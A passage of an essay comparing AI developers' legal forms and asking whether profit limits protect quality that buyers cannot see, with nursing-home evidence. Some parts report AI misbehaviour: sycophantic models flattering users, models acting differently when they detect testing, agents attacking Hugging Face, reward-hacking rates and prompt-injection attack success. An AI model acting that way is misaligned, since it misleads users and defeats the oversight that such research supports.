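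Guessing can make a model look better informed. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and one guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest while the other guesses wrongly on 60%. The first gives 620 answers, 3% of them wrong, and the second gives 840, 29% of them wrong. A user who cannot check the answers sees only that the second model answers more questions. A law firm could test both models on 200 questions with known answers and would find about 4 wrong answers from the first and 48 from the second. Members of the public can seldom run this test, because they mostly ask about things they don't know.

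Publishing the rate may encourage developers to lower it. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put the rate for Google's best model at 88%. Part of the later fall could come from changes to the test, since Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. OpenAI's 59% suggests that publishing a score is not enough to make a developer improve.

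Buyers who care about errors may have little influence if most customers do not. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models sellers who choose which AI model to use and how carefully to verify its answers. Some of their users would lose far more from a wrong answer than the service costs, while others want entertainment and find errors merely annoying. The mix of users affects both quality and price, so how well a doctor is protected from errors may depend on how many other users of the service have similar needs.

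A developer's data handling is harder to check than its product's factual accuracy, because no public record shows what the developer did with a conversation. A business could plant a distinctive invented record in its conversations and ask later models about it. If a model repeated the record, that would be strong evidence that the developer had broken a promise not to train on those conversations. If no model did, that would prove little, because a model can learn from text without repeating it. Large customers can instead demand a right to inspect the developer's records. Individual subscribers lack that bargaining power and depend on leaks, insiders or regulators.

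### Effects that build up over months

Some faults are hard to detect because users like them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

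The reputation argument assumes that customers punish a fall in quality once they experience it, but in this case they rewarded it. OpenAI had already made this mistake with a real product in April 2025, when it tested an update to the model behind ChatGPT on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the full release (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The quick withdrawal shows that the public can spot flattery when it is sudden and crude. If flattery increased slowly over many updates, users would have no obvious before and after to compare.

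Researchers who compare groups can find effects that individual users miss. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who gave up AI became less lonely than those who didn't. The benefit was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. This study is weaker evidence of harm than the experiment, because people chose how much to use the service and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

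Lawsuits can also reveal harm, but they come late. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other US state attorneys general sued in October, almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. More than a dozen private suits were also pending. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for different age groups, and the courts have yet to rule.

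A delay this long makes reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller needs a premium of about 40% of what it saves by cheating to have a reason not to cheat if buyers take four years on average to notice, and less than 1% if they take a month.

### Dangerous behavior

A buyer who tests a model for dangerous behavior will usually see only what happens often. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations. A buyer who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the model has 100 million conversations a day, its developer has about 1,000 such incidents to find daily. The developer can therefore learn much more than even its most careful customer, depending on how hard it chooses to look.

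Specialists are more likely to find the behavior if they try to provoke it than if they wait for it. But models now often detect that they are being tested, so good behavior during testing is weaker evidence of good behavior in ordinary use. The public cannot search systematically or judge whether someone else has searched well. Customers' own checks are therefore a weaker substitute for a founder's conscience or a limit on profit here than for any other quality in the table.

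### How much do public benchmarks help?

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, give the public some of the knowledge that a testing team gives a business, but developers run and report many of them themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed several scores within hours of publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to track the changes. OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate on its own test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. It also changed a rival model's mathematics score from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%.

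OpenAI replied that scores normally vary by a few points and that it was correcting them to give its best estimate. Some changes did favor Anthropic's models, which is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI altered the scores only to make itself look better. But outsiders could not check the work, which is a more lasting problem. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical document for Astra gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. A buyer could easily compare OpenAI's 4.2% with a hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis, even though Artificial Analysis uses different questions and may count errors differently.

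Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that measures how efficiently AI learns new skills, Astra scored 99.9% with special supporting software and 62.7% with the standard set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Even the lower score was well above that of any other publicly available model at the time. Both scores are accurate, but a customer who opens ChatGPT may not get either level of performance. OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort setting.

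Independent testing stops developers from choosing the set-up that gives their model the best score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also keeps some of its factual questions private, so developers cannot train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which suggests that memorized answers were not inflating the results. But tests become less useful as models improve. The firm's overall index went from version 4.2 in September 2026 to version 5.0 by November, so buyers cannot directly compare scores from the two versions.

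A model can also do well on tests and still disappoint people. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants, and reports that most feedback was negative. This is one blogger's reading of other people's reactions, but it is what we would expect, because developers improve what benchmarks measure and leave users to discover the other weaknesses.

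### When few buyers understand quality

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) uses a theoretical model of two firms to study how competition affects a quality that most buyers cannot see. Each firm offers either a basic AI model or a reliable one. Users differ in which firm suits them, for example because one firm's product works with software they already have. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth v to each user, but it is slower, which reduces each user's benefit by ℓ. A firm that offers it pays c more per user to run it and a fixed amount F to develop it.

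A firm can buy a truthful certificate showing that its model is reliable. Only a share u of users understand the certificate, while everyone notices the slower speed. On average, users therefore value the reliable model's advantage at

u × v − ℓ

although its true advantage is v − ℓ.

For example, let v = 20, ℓ = 2, c = 3 and F = 4, and let the most loyal users be willing to pay 10 extra to stay with their preferred firm. If both firms sell basic models, each earns 5 per potential user. The table shows what one firm would earn, before the cost of the certificate, if it switched to the reliable model while its rival kept the basic one.

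| Users who understand the certificate | Price of the reliable model | Its share of the market | Profit of the firm that switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 14.7 | 58% | 2.8 |
| 75% | 16.3 | 67% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 75% | 7.3 |

Switching is profitable only if more than about 76% of users understand the certificate. Below that, both firms sell basic models, even though users and firms together would gain from a reliable one. If half of users understood the certificate, the combined gain would be about 4.7 after paying for development. Zhang, Li and Bao call this a quality trap. It arises because users who ignore the certificate still benefit from fewer errors but will not pay extra for reliability, so the firm bears its full cost but collects only part of its value.

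Disclosure helps by raising the share of users who understand, but whether it changes a firm's choice of model can depend on who pays for it. Suppose a firm could raise that share from 50% to 88% by spending 1.8 on certification. Its profit would be 4.3, less than the 5 it earns from the basic model. If a public body achieved the same increase by making test results easier to understand, at no cost to the firm, the profit would be about 6.1, and the firm would switch from the basic model.

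Liability works even if users understand nothing, because it makes errors expensive for the firm. In the example with half of users informed, the reliable model becomes worth offering once it saves the firm about 5.3 per user in expected damages. A minimum standard that bans the basic model is cruder and leaves people better off overall only if v − ℓ − c is greater than 2F. That condition holds here, since 15 is more than 8, but it would fail for a brainstorming tool where fewer errors were worth only 8 to each user.

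Zhang, Li and Bao assume that both firms want as much profit as possible. A developer willing to accept less could sell the reliable model. With half of users informed, it would earn 2.8 instead of 5, which is enough to stay in business. Legal form could therefore matter here, if the people in charge value reliability for its own sake and their investors accept the lower profit. A limit on profit would not make a founder who doesn't care about reliability choose the reliable model.

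The model also assumes that users who understand a certificate act on it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in a simulated market. Over ten rounds of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants either decided for themselves or chose one of ten AI systems, some of them poor, to decide for them. Without any information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common, and they learned little from experience.

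When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided the poor ones much more often. This made up for a doubling in the number of poor systems, even though participants could not see a second score for the quality of each system's data. In the market with the most poor systems, participants who saw both scores still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over all of them. A simple, honest label seems to help more than one would expect from an incomplete measure. However, the experiment guaranteed that its labels were accurate, and a developer's own claims come with no such guarantee.

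### Harm that buyers have no reason to prevent

Better information helps strangers much less than it helps customers. If a trusted label showed that one AI model helps criminals write malicious software and that an otherwise identical model refuses, a criminal who read it would choose the dangerous model. An honest customer harms nobody with either model, so switching to the safer one protects strangers only by moving one subscription from one developer to another. If the safer model costs $2 a month more, even a conscientious customer may decide that so small an effect is not worth the money.

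In the credence-good model, protecting strangers adds nothing to v, the value of reliability to the user. If that protection makes the product slower or more restrictive, the firm loses customers by offering it, even if every user understands the certificate perfectly.

The buyer, the user and the victim may also be different people in an ordinary business transaction. A bank's managers might buy an AI system that its staff use to judge loans, and its errors would harm rejected applicants. The bank has some reason to prevent these errors, since applicants could sue or complain to a regulator. Victims of a fraud or cyberattack usually have no dealings with the developer's customers.

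Information can still help third parties if it reaches people who can act for them, such as courts, regulators or staff. So for harm to third parties, whether someone with power over the developer understands a test result matters more than how many customers do.

### The legal form is hard to judge too

Contract failure theory assumes that buyers can at least see whether a seller has limited its profits. AI buyers often could not, because OpenAI's profit caps and the terms for overriding Anthropic's trust were only partly public. Even published terms can be unclear. Journalists who read Anthropic's listing documents disagreed about who controls one of its board seats.

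The detection probability therefore applies to a company's legal form as well as to its product. A customer who chose xAI for its public-benefit status could have kept relying on that status for about a year after the company dropped it.

Professional investors can pay lawyers to read a company's charter, but they may be looking for ways around its limit on profit. Customers want the limit to hold but rarely have lawyers to check it. Attorneys general can demand documents, so they are better judges of a company's legal form than the customers it is supposed to reassure.

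### What could make hidden faults easier to find?

*Audits* suit promises that can be checked against records. An auditor with access to a developer's training data can check whether it includes customers' conversations, which nobody could reliably learn from the model's answers. The chance of catching a breach depends on how much the auditor examines. Checking one randomly chosen month each year would catch a breach that lasted all year, but would have only a 1 in 12 chance of catching one that lasted a single month. An auditor whom the developer hires and can replace also has a reason to be lenient.

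*Outside evaluators* can search for dangerous behavior that ordinary customers would never encounter. They need early access to the model and enough time to test it, but a developer that grants access voluntarily can also restrict it. Their results also go out of date quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and argues for overseeing the company and its safety practices instead of approving models one at a time.

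Ball proposes voluntary *certification* of developers by private bodies that the government would authorize and supervise. Developers that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Several certifiers would compete, which would let them try different methods but could also tempt them to attract developers with easy standards. Ball includes safeguards against this.

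Ball's scheme rewards certified developers by protecting them from lawsuits. But people harmed by misuse are mostly strangers to the developer, and suing is one of the few ways they can get compensation from it. The protection is worthwhile only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Zhang, Li and Bao suggest a milder version, in which certification reduces liability. Certification also does not cover developers that refuse to take part. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argue that private governance has a real role but "cannot do the things that only the government can".

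*Insurance* gives the insurer a financial reason to investigate how safe a developer is. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, its insurer must charge at least $20 million a year. A developer that could prove it had halved the risk would save $10 million a year, and outsiders could judge its safety partly from the price of its policy. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and new kinds of AI accident have no such history. Insurers also care only about harm that the developer would have to pay for, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer as well.

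*Staff who speak out* can reveal what no outside test would find. Suppose 50 employees know that a developer is breaking a promise, and each has a 2% chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64% a year. If fear of dismissal or of losing valuable shares cuts each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. Legal protection for whistleblowers can therefore greatly raise the chance of detection, while paying staff in shares can lower it.

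A company can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. If one employee gives a technical warning and the company denies it, outsiders may struggle to tell who is right. Staff also cannot report a problem that nobody inside has noticed, which OpenAI says was the case when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

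## Do non-profits deliver better quality in practice?

If contract failure theory is right, a limit on profit should matter most where buyers are least able to find hidden faults. Too few companies build leading AI models to test this directly, but there are thousands of both non-profit and for-profit nursing homes. Nursing homes were one of Hansmann's main examples, and governments inspect them and collect standard medical records, so researchers can measure aspects of quality that residents cannot judge for themselves.

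### Staffing and pressure ulcers

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant differences favored non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 studies had less consistent results. The review also pooled results for the four most often reported measures. In the pooled results, a ratio above 1 means that non-profits had more of the thing measured.

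| Measure | Non-profit compared with for-profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Residents with pressure ulcers (odds) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Residents in physical restraints (odds) | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four ratios favor non-profits, but the intervals for restraints and inspection faults include 1, so those gaps could be due to chance. The other two gaps are clear but modest. If 10% of residents in for-profit homes had pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position, the pooled figure implies about 9.2% in non-profits. Even so, Comondore and colleagues estimated that the United States would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if non-profits provided all the care.

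Single studies can show much larger gaps than the pooled figure for inspection faults. Government inspectors who visited 13,693 American nursing homes in 1998 cited for-profits for poor care 46.5% more often than non-profits, according to UCSF's *For-profit nursing homes more likely than non-profits to be cited* (2001). The size of the gap evidently depends on the place, the period and the method of comparison.

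*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) argues that for-profit ownership itself causes worse care, mainly through staffing. Staff are a nursing home's largest expense, and homes with more nurses tend to have better outcomes. The paper also cites a study of 952 for-profit homes in California, in which inspectors found more serious faults in the most profitable group than in the three less profitable ones. Because all the homes were for-profit, this result supports the idea that profit and quality compete for the same money, but it does not show how much a non-profit would have spent on care.

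### Who chooses which home?

If non-profit nursing homes tend to attract sicker or healthier people than for-profit ones, their outcomes will make their care look worse or better than it is. Researchers can't ethically assign frail people to homes at random, so Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) used geography instead.

The study covered patients who entered American nursing homes between January 2004 and June 2005 for a short stay after leaving hospital. For each patient, it compared the distance to the nearest non-profit home with the distance to the nearest for-profit one. People tend to choose a home nearby, but the difference between these distances should have little to do with how ill they are.

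In an invented example of the method, 50% of patients who live closer to a non-profit home enter one, compared with 30% of those who live closer to a for-profit home. Within 30 days, 19% of the first group and 20% of the second are back in hospital. For every 100 patients, living closer to a non-profit therefore leads 20 more to enter one and prevents one return to hospital. Among patients whose choice depends on distance, entering a non-profit prevents about one return for every 20 patients, which cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points.

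Grabowski and colleagues found that patients in non-profits had fewer hospital stays within 30 days and made greater gains in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. Without the correction for distance, the results varied from one measure to another and would have suggested no systematic link between ownership and quality, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013). Non-profits may therefore have been treating patients who were harder to help. The method could still mislead if non-profits cluster in areas where people are healthier for unrecorded reasons.

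Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of nursing home ownership on hospitalization of long-stay residents*, applied the same method to people who stayed longer. Non-profits' advantage was at least as large after the correction as before it. But Hirth and colleagues also found signs that non-profits sent fewer residents to hospital because they had a different threshold for transferring them, so their lower hospitalization rate may not mean that their residents were healthier.

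The difference in thresholds may come from the profit motive. Ronald and colleagues suggest that for-profit homes transfer sick residents partly to avoid the cost of nursing them. The residents then face infections, falls and confusion in hospital. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, usually pays the bill, so some of the harm falls on taxpayers, who have no say in the choice of home.

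### Does the gap widen when nobody is watching?

*Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (Chou, 2002) tested the central prediction of contract failure theory in nursing homes, treating residents without visiting relatives as those for whom information was poorest. Differences between for-profit and non-profit homes appeared among these residents. That is good evidence for the theory, because if non-profits were generally better run, the differences would show up among all residents. But residents without visitors may also differ in their health or in how they chose a home.

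*Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* predicts that for-profit homes will match non-profits on features that customers see and understand, but fall short on costly features that they do not. The pooled results fit this loosely. Non-profits had clearly fewer pressure ulcers, which clothes and bedding hide from visitors, while the difference in the use of restraints, which visitors can easily see, was uncertain. However, the two estimates, 0.91 and 0.93, are almost the same, so they do little to confirm the prediction.

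Price also seems to matter. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* sorts 10,168 German homes into five price groups and compares the for-profits and non-profits in each group on six categories of quality. For-profits scored lower in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but the significant differences were mainly among the cheaper homes and disappeared in the most expensive group. Shapiro's theory of reputation would predict this if expensive homes earn a premium they could lose. Expensive homes may also have enough money for good care under any owner.

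The German differences were small. Price and legal form together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality. However, most homes received very good ratings, so the ratings may miss real differences in care.

### When the owner changes

Comparing a home before and after a change of owner controls for many lasting differences between homes. Ronald and colleagues cite research from the United States and Sweden in which some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit. Homes that became non-profit generally improved, but the improvement began before the conversion, so something other than legal form must have contributed, such as new managers or a buyer who preferred homes that were already getting better.

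For-profit owners also differ from one another. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared changes in 302 for-profit homes bought by private equity firms with changes in 9,562 other for-profit homes over the same period. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, usually planning to sell them at a profit within a few years. After the purchases, residents had more emergency visits and more hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can often manage, and their care cost more. The homes were for-profit before and after, so a study that recorded only legal form would have missed the change in ownership.

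### Hospitals, dialysis and child care

The evidence from hospitals is less favourable to non-profits. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan studied a Californian program that began paying hospitals much more for treating large numbers of poor patients. Non-profit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones, and Duggan concluded that their managers were no more altruistic than those at for-profit hospitals. Government-owned hospitals behaved differently, mainly because the local governments that supported them could take the extra money back. The extra spending did not measurably improve the health of the poor.

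Duggan's result is about which patients hospitals pursue, so it does not contradict the evidence that non-profit nursing homes give better care. But it suggests that non-profits pursue profitable customers much as other sellers do. Glaeser and Shleifer's model allows for this, because a non-profit's founder still gains something from a surplus.

Studies of hospitals that became for-profit have reached different conclusions. *Are For-Profit Hospital Conversions Harmful to Patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) found that death rates rose in the first one or two years after conversion, while staffing fell and profits increased. The effect was much weaker later. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in the medical journal *JAMA*, compared 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals became more profitable, but their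 death rates and quality of care changed no differently from those of the other hospitals. Medicare began publishing quality scores for hospitals in 2005, so better monitoring may explain why the later conversions did less harm, though neither study tested this.

The evidence on nursing homes is closer to the evidence on dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) pooled eight studies in *JAMA* and found that patients at for-profit dialysis centers had an 8% higher risk of death than those at non-profit centers. Ronald and colleagues also cite two Canadian studies that found better quality in non-profit child care. Patients and parents may choose a provider for reasons that also affect the outcome, and neither set of studies used a correction like Grabowski's.

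### Better care that does not win the market

Non-profits' better care may cost more. *Where's the evidence?*, a review of research on the economics of care homes, covers six studies that compared for-profit homes with other kinds, and in all six the for-profits provided care at the lowest cost. They may be cheaper partly because they are more efficient and partly because they employ fewer staff. Buyers who cannot judge quality cannot tell which, so they may mistake an understaffed home for good value.

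Non-profits have not taken over the industry either, though contract failure theory might lead us to expect it. Ronald and colleagues report that for-profits held 67% of American nursing home beds in 2008. Their share in Britain rose from 74% in 2007 to 78% in 2012. Governments pay for most of this care in industrialized countries and may put low prices first. For-profit chains can also sell shares to pay for new homes. A form that produces somewhat better quality can therefore still lose market share to one that grows faster.

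Non-profits may improve the care their competitors provide. Ronald and colleagues report that quality is generally better in regions where public or non-profit homes dominate, including in the for-profit homes. They suggest that the dominant group raises the standard everyone expects. If so, comparing non-profit and for-profit homes within one region understates what non-profits contribute, because the for-profits have already improved to keep up.

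### How AI developers score

For AI, scorecards are the nearest equivalent to inspection records. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using evidence the institute had collected up to June 3. The overall score is the average of the six areas, with an F counted as 0 and an A+ as 4.3.

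Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The table shows all nine companies in the safety index and the most relevant of the 16.

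| Company | Legal form | Safety index, 2026 | White House commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | PBC with a non-profit parent; capped-profit in 2024 | 2.28 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 | 67% |
| Z.ai (China) | Ordinary company | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Ordinary company | 0.87 | Not scored |
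| xAI | Ordinary company; benefit corporation until May 2024 | 0.65 | Not scored |
| DeepSeek (China) | Ordinary company | 0.47 | Not scored |
| Mistral (France) | Ordinary company | 0.33 | Not scored |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Not scored | 73% |
| Amazon | Ordinary company | Not scored | 67% |
| Inflection | PBC | Not scored | 37% |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second on both lists. If form had nothing to do with the scores, two particular companies out of nine would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. But public-benefit status alone evidently does not produce a high score. Inflection, a public benefit corporation without the extra controls that Anthropic and OpenAI have, satisfied only 11 of the 30 White House indicators, as many as the data company Palantir.

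Several of the gaps are too small to mean much. On the White House list, OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Two scorers judged every case separately and initially disagreed on about a quarter of them, so one or two indicators could easily have been scored differently. Ordinary companies also did better on some points. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough authority.

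The safety index is also partly circular, because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. The effect is probably small. If the four governance indicators counted equally, structure would make up one twenty-fourth of the total, and moving from an F to an A would change the overall score by only about 0.17. Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.65. But the experts could choose their own weights, so structure may have counted for more. A stricter check is to leave out governance and average the published letter grades for the other five areas. Anthropic then scores about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0, so the order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears.

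### What the scorers could not see

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, so a company that kept a promise without documenting it scored zero. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, and the average was 17%. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

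The institute also drew on news reports, outside tests and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It had no reliable way to judge how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft. Its evidence ended about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not affect OpenAI's grade.

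These limits may favor developers with an unusual structure. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason both to adopt a mission-led structure and to publish long safety documents, whatever it does in private. By contrast, inspectors visit nursing homes whether or not the owners want to look responsible.

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, published results on reward hacking, in which models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two leading models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

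Google did best on another test, which measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The attacks succeeded against its two Gemini 4 models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. The ranking therefore depends on which fault is tested, and it can also depend on who runs the test. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so he has ties to one of the companies ranked. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

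Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a different kind of test, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, still answer harmless ones, and keep refusing when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. Repeating such tests over several years could show whether a developer's models became more or less safe after its legal form changed.

### Similar conduct under different forms

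*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, concludes that, whatever their structure, the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict. Lévesque attributes this mainly to the cost of training and running the models.

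The safety index supports part of this argument. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and some cited what competitors might do. All four had also moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models. Four companies with three different structures moved in the same direction, which suggests that competition influenced these decisions more than legal form.

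But Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that financial interests always win, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. We can also learn little about how a developer would behave without pressure from investors and computer suppliers by comparing companies that all depend on the same ones. In the nursing home studies, non-profits faced similar costs to for-profits and could still survive while spending more on staff. No leading AI developer has remained a pure non-profit, so nobody can make the same comparison in AI.

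### Why nine companies cannot isolate the effect of form

The effect of legal form is hard to separate from the effect of the founders' values. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual legal forms, average about 2.5 on the safety index, and the seven ordinary companies average about 0.9. The scores would look much the same if legal form had no effect, but a founder's concern for safety raised a company's score by about 1.5 and only concerned founders chose unusual forms. Google DeepMind is a partial check, since its founders also worried about advanced AI but ended up in an ordinary company. Its score of 2.01 is much closer to the first group's average than to the second's, which suggests that founders' values matter a great deal, though this is only one company.

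*Size and experience* matter too. The six highest scorers on the White House list were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on managing AI risks. They averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. Four of the six are ordinary companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

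A company's *customers* can also push it towards safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for evidence of testing before they sign a contract, whereas Meta earns most of its money from advertising. The *country* where a developer is based affects what it publishes. Chinese companies follow rules that put less emphasis on voluntary public documents. The institute gave its experts a summary of those rules to make the grading fairer, but all three Chinese companies still scored below 1.

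Researchers can normally account for such differences by comparing companies that differ only in form. Among 13,693 nursing homes, they can find many pairs of similar size, in similar places, with similar residents, but nine AI developers are too few to match on founders, size, age, customers and country.

### A better test

Researchers could compare a developer before and after it changes form, which would keep its founders, customers and country roughly constant. They would also have to follow developers whose form did not change, because competition and new laws affect all developers. Braun and colleagues used this method for nursing homes. Suppose that a developer gave outside experts 30 days to test each model before the change and 20 days afterwards, while similar developers that kept their form went from 28 days to 24. The first developer cut testing time by 10 days and the others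 by 4, so the change of form could account for about 6 days.

Three changes at AI developers could be studied in this way, and each has a complication.

| Change | Date | What changed | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI gave up benefit corporation status | May 2024 | Its directors' legal duty to consider the public | Musk controlled the company before and after, and it was barely a year old |
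| OpenAI removed its profit caps | October 2025 | Investors' share of very large profits | Two attorneys general imposed safety conditions as part of the same change |
| Anthropic listed its shares | November 2026 | Who owns much of the company | The founders and the trust kept control |

xAI was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court a year after it had given up the status, according to the Future of Life Institute. Any change in its conduct during that year could not have been a response to public criticism of the decision. But the company had published so little by May 2024 that there is almost no earlier conduct to compare.

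OpenAI has a longer record, and the safety index allows a first, rough comparison. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition, published shortly after the removal of the caps, to C in the summer 2026 edition. The change may be tiny, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell, although none of them changed its legal form between the two editions. OpenAI had announced its plan to restructure in December 2024, so it may have begun to behave differently long before the legal change.

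Anthropic's listing offers the best chance to decide on a test in advance. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) dates the start of trading to November 19, 2026, and asks who can refuse when commercial interests and the mission collide. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary of the AI Now report, predicts that listings will further weaken the incentive to put mission first. It also notes possible benefits, because listed companies must disclose more and activists can buy their shares. Researchers could choose measures now, such as how long outside testers get with each model or how many published safety promises a company withdraws, and use them to compare Anthropic with OpenAI and Google over the next few years.

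Companies outside AI can also serve as cases, such as Veeva Systems, a software company that Ortutay mentions. It went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Although Veeva is much smaller than Anthropic, it has years of public accounts from before and after the change. These would show whether profits changed, but it would be harder to measure whether the public benefited. Ortutay notes the same difficulty for AI companies whose stated missions are very broad.

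A handful of such comparisons would still be weak evidence compared with the nursing home research. Regulators could improve the evidence by requiring every large developer to report the same facts about testing, incidents and staff, as American nursing homes must report their residents' condition. Researchers could then study developers that change form without relying on what those companies choose to reveal.

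### Does the public trust non-profit developers more?

A profit limit can win customers only if they know about it and trust the developer more because of it. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in 2018 how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military. Slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies (44%) and in non-profit AI organizations, for which the survey gave OpenAI as an example.

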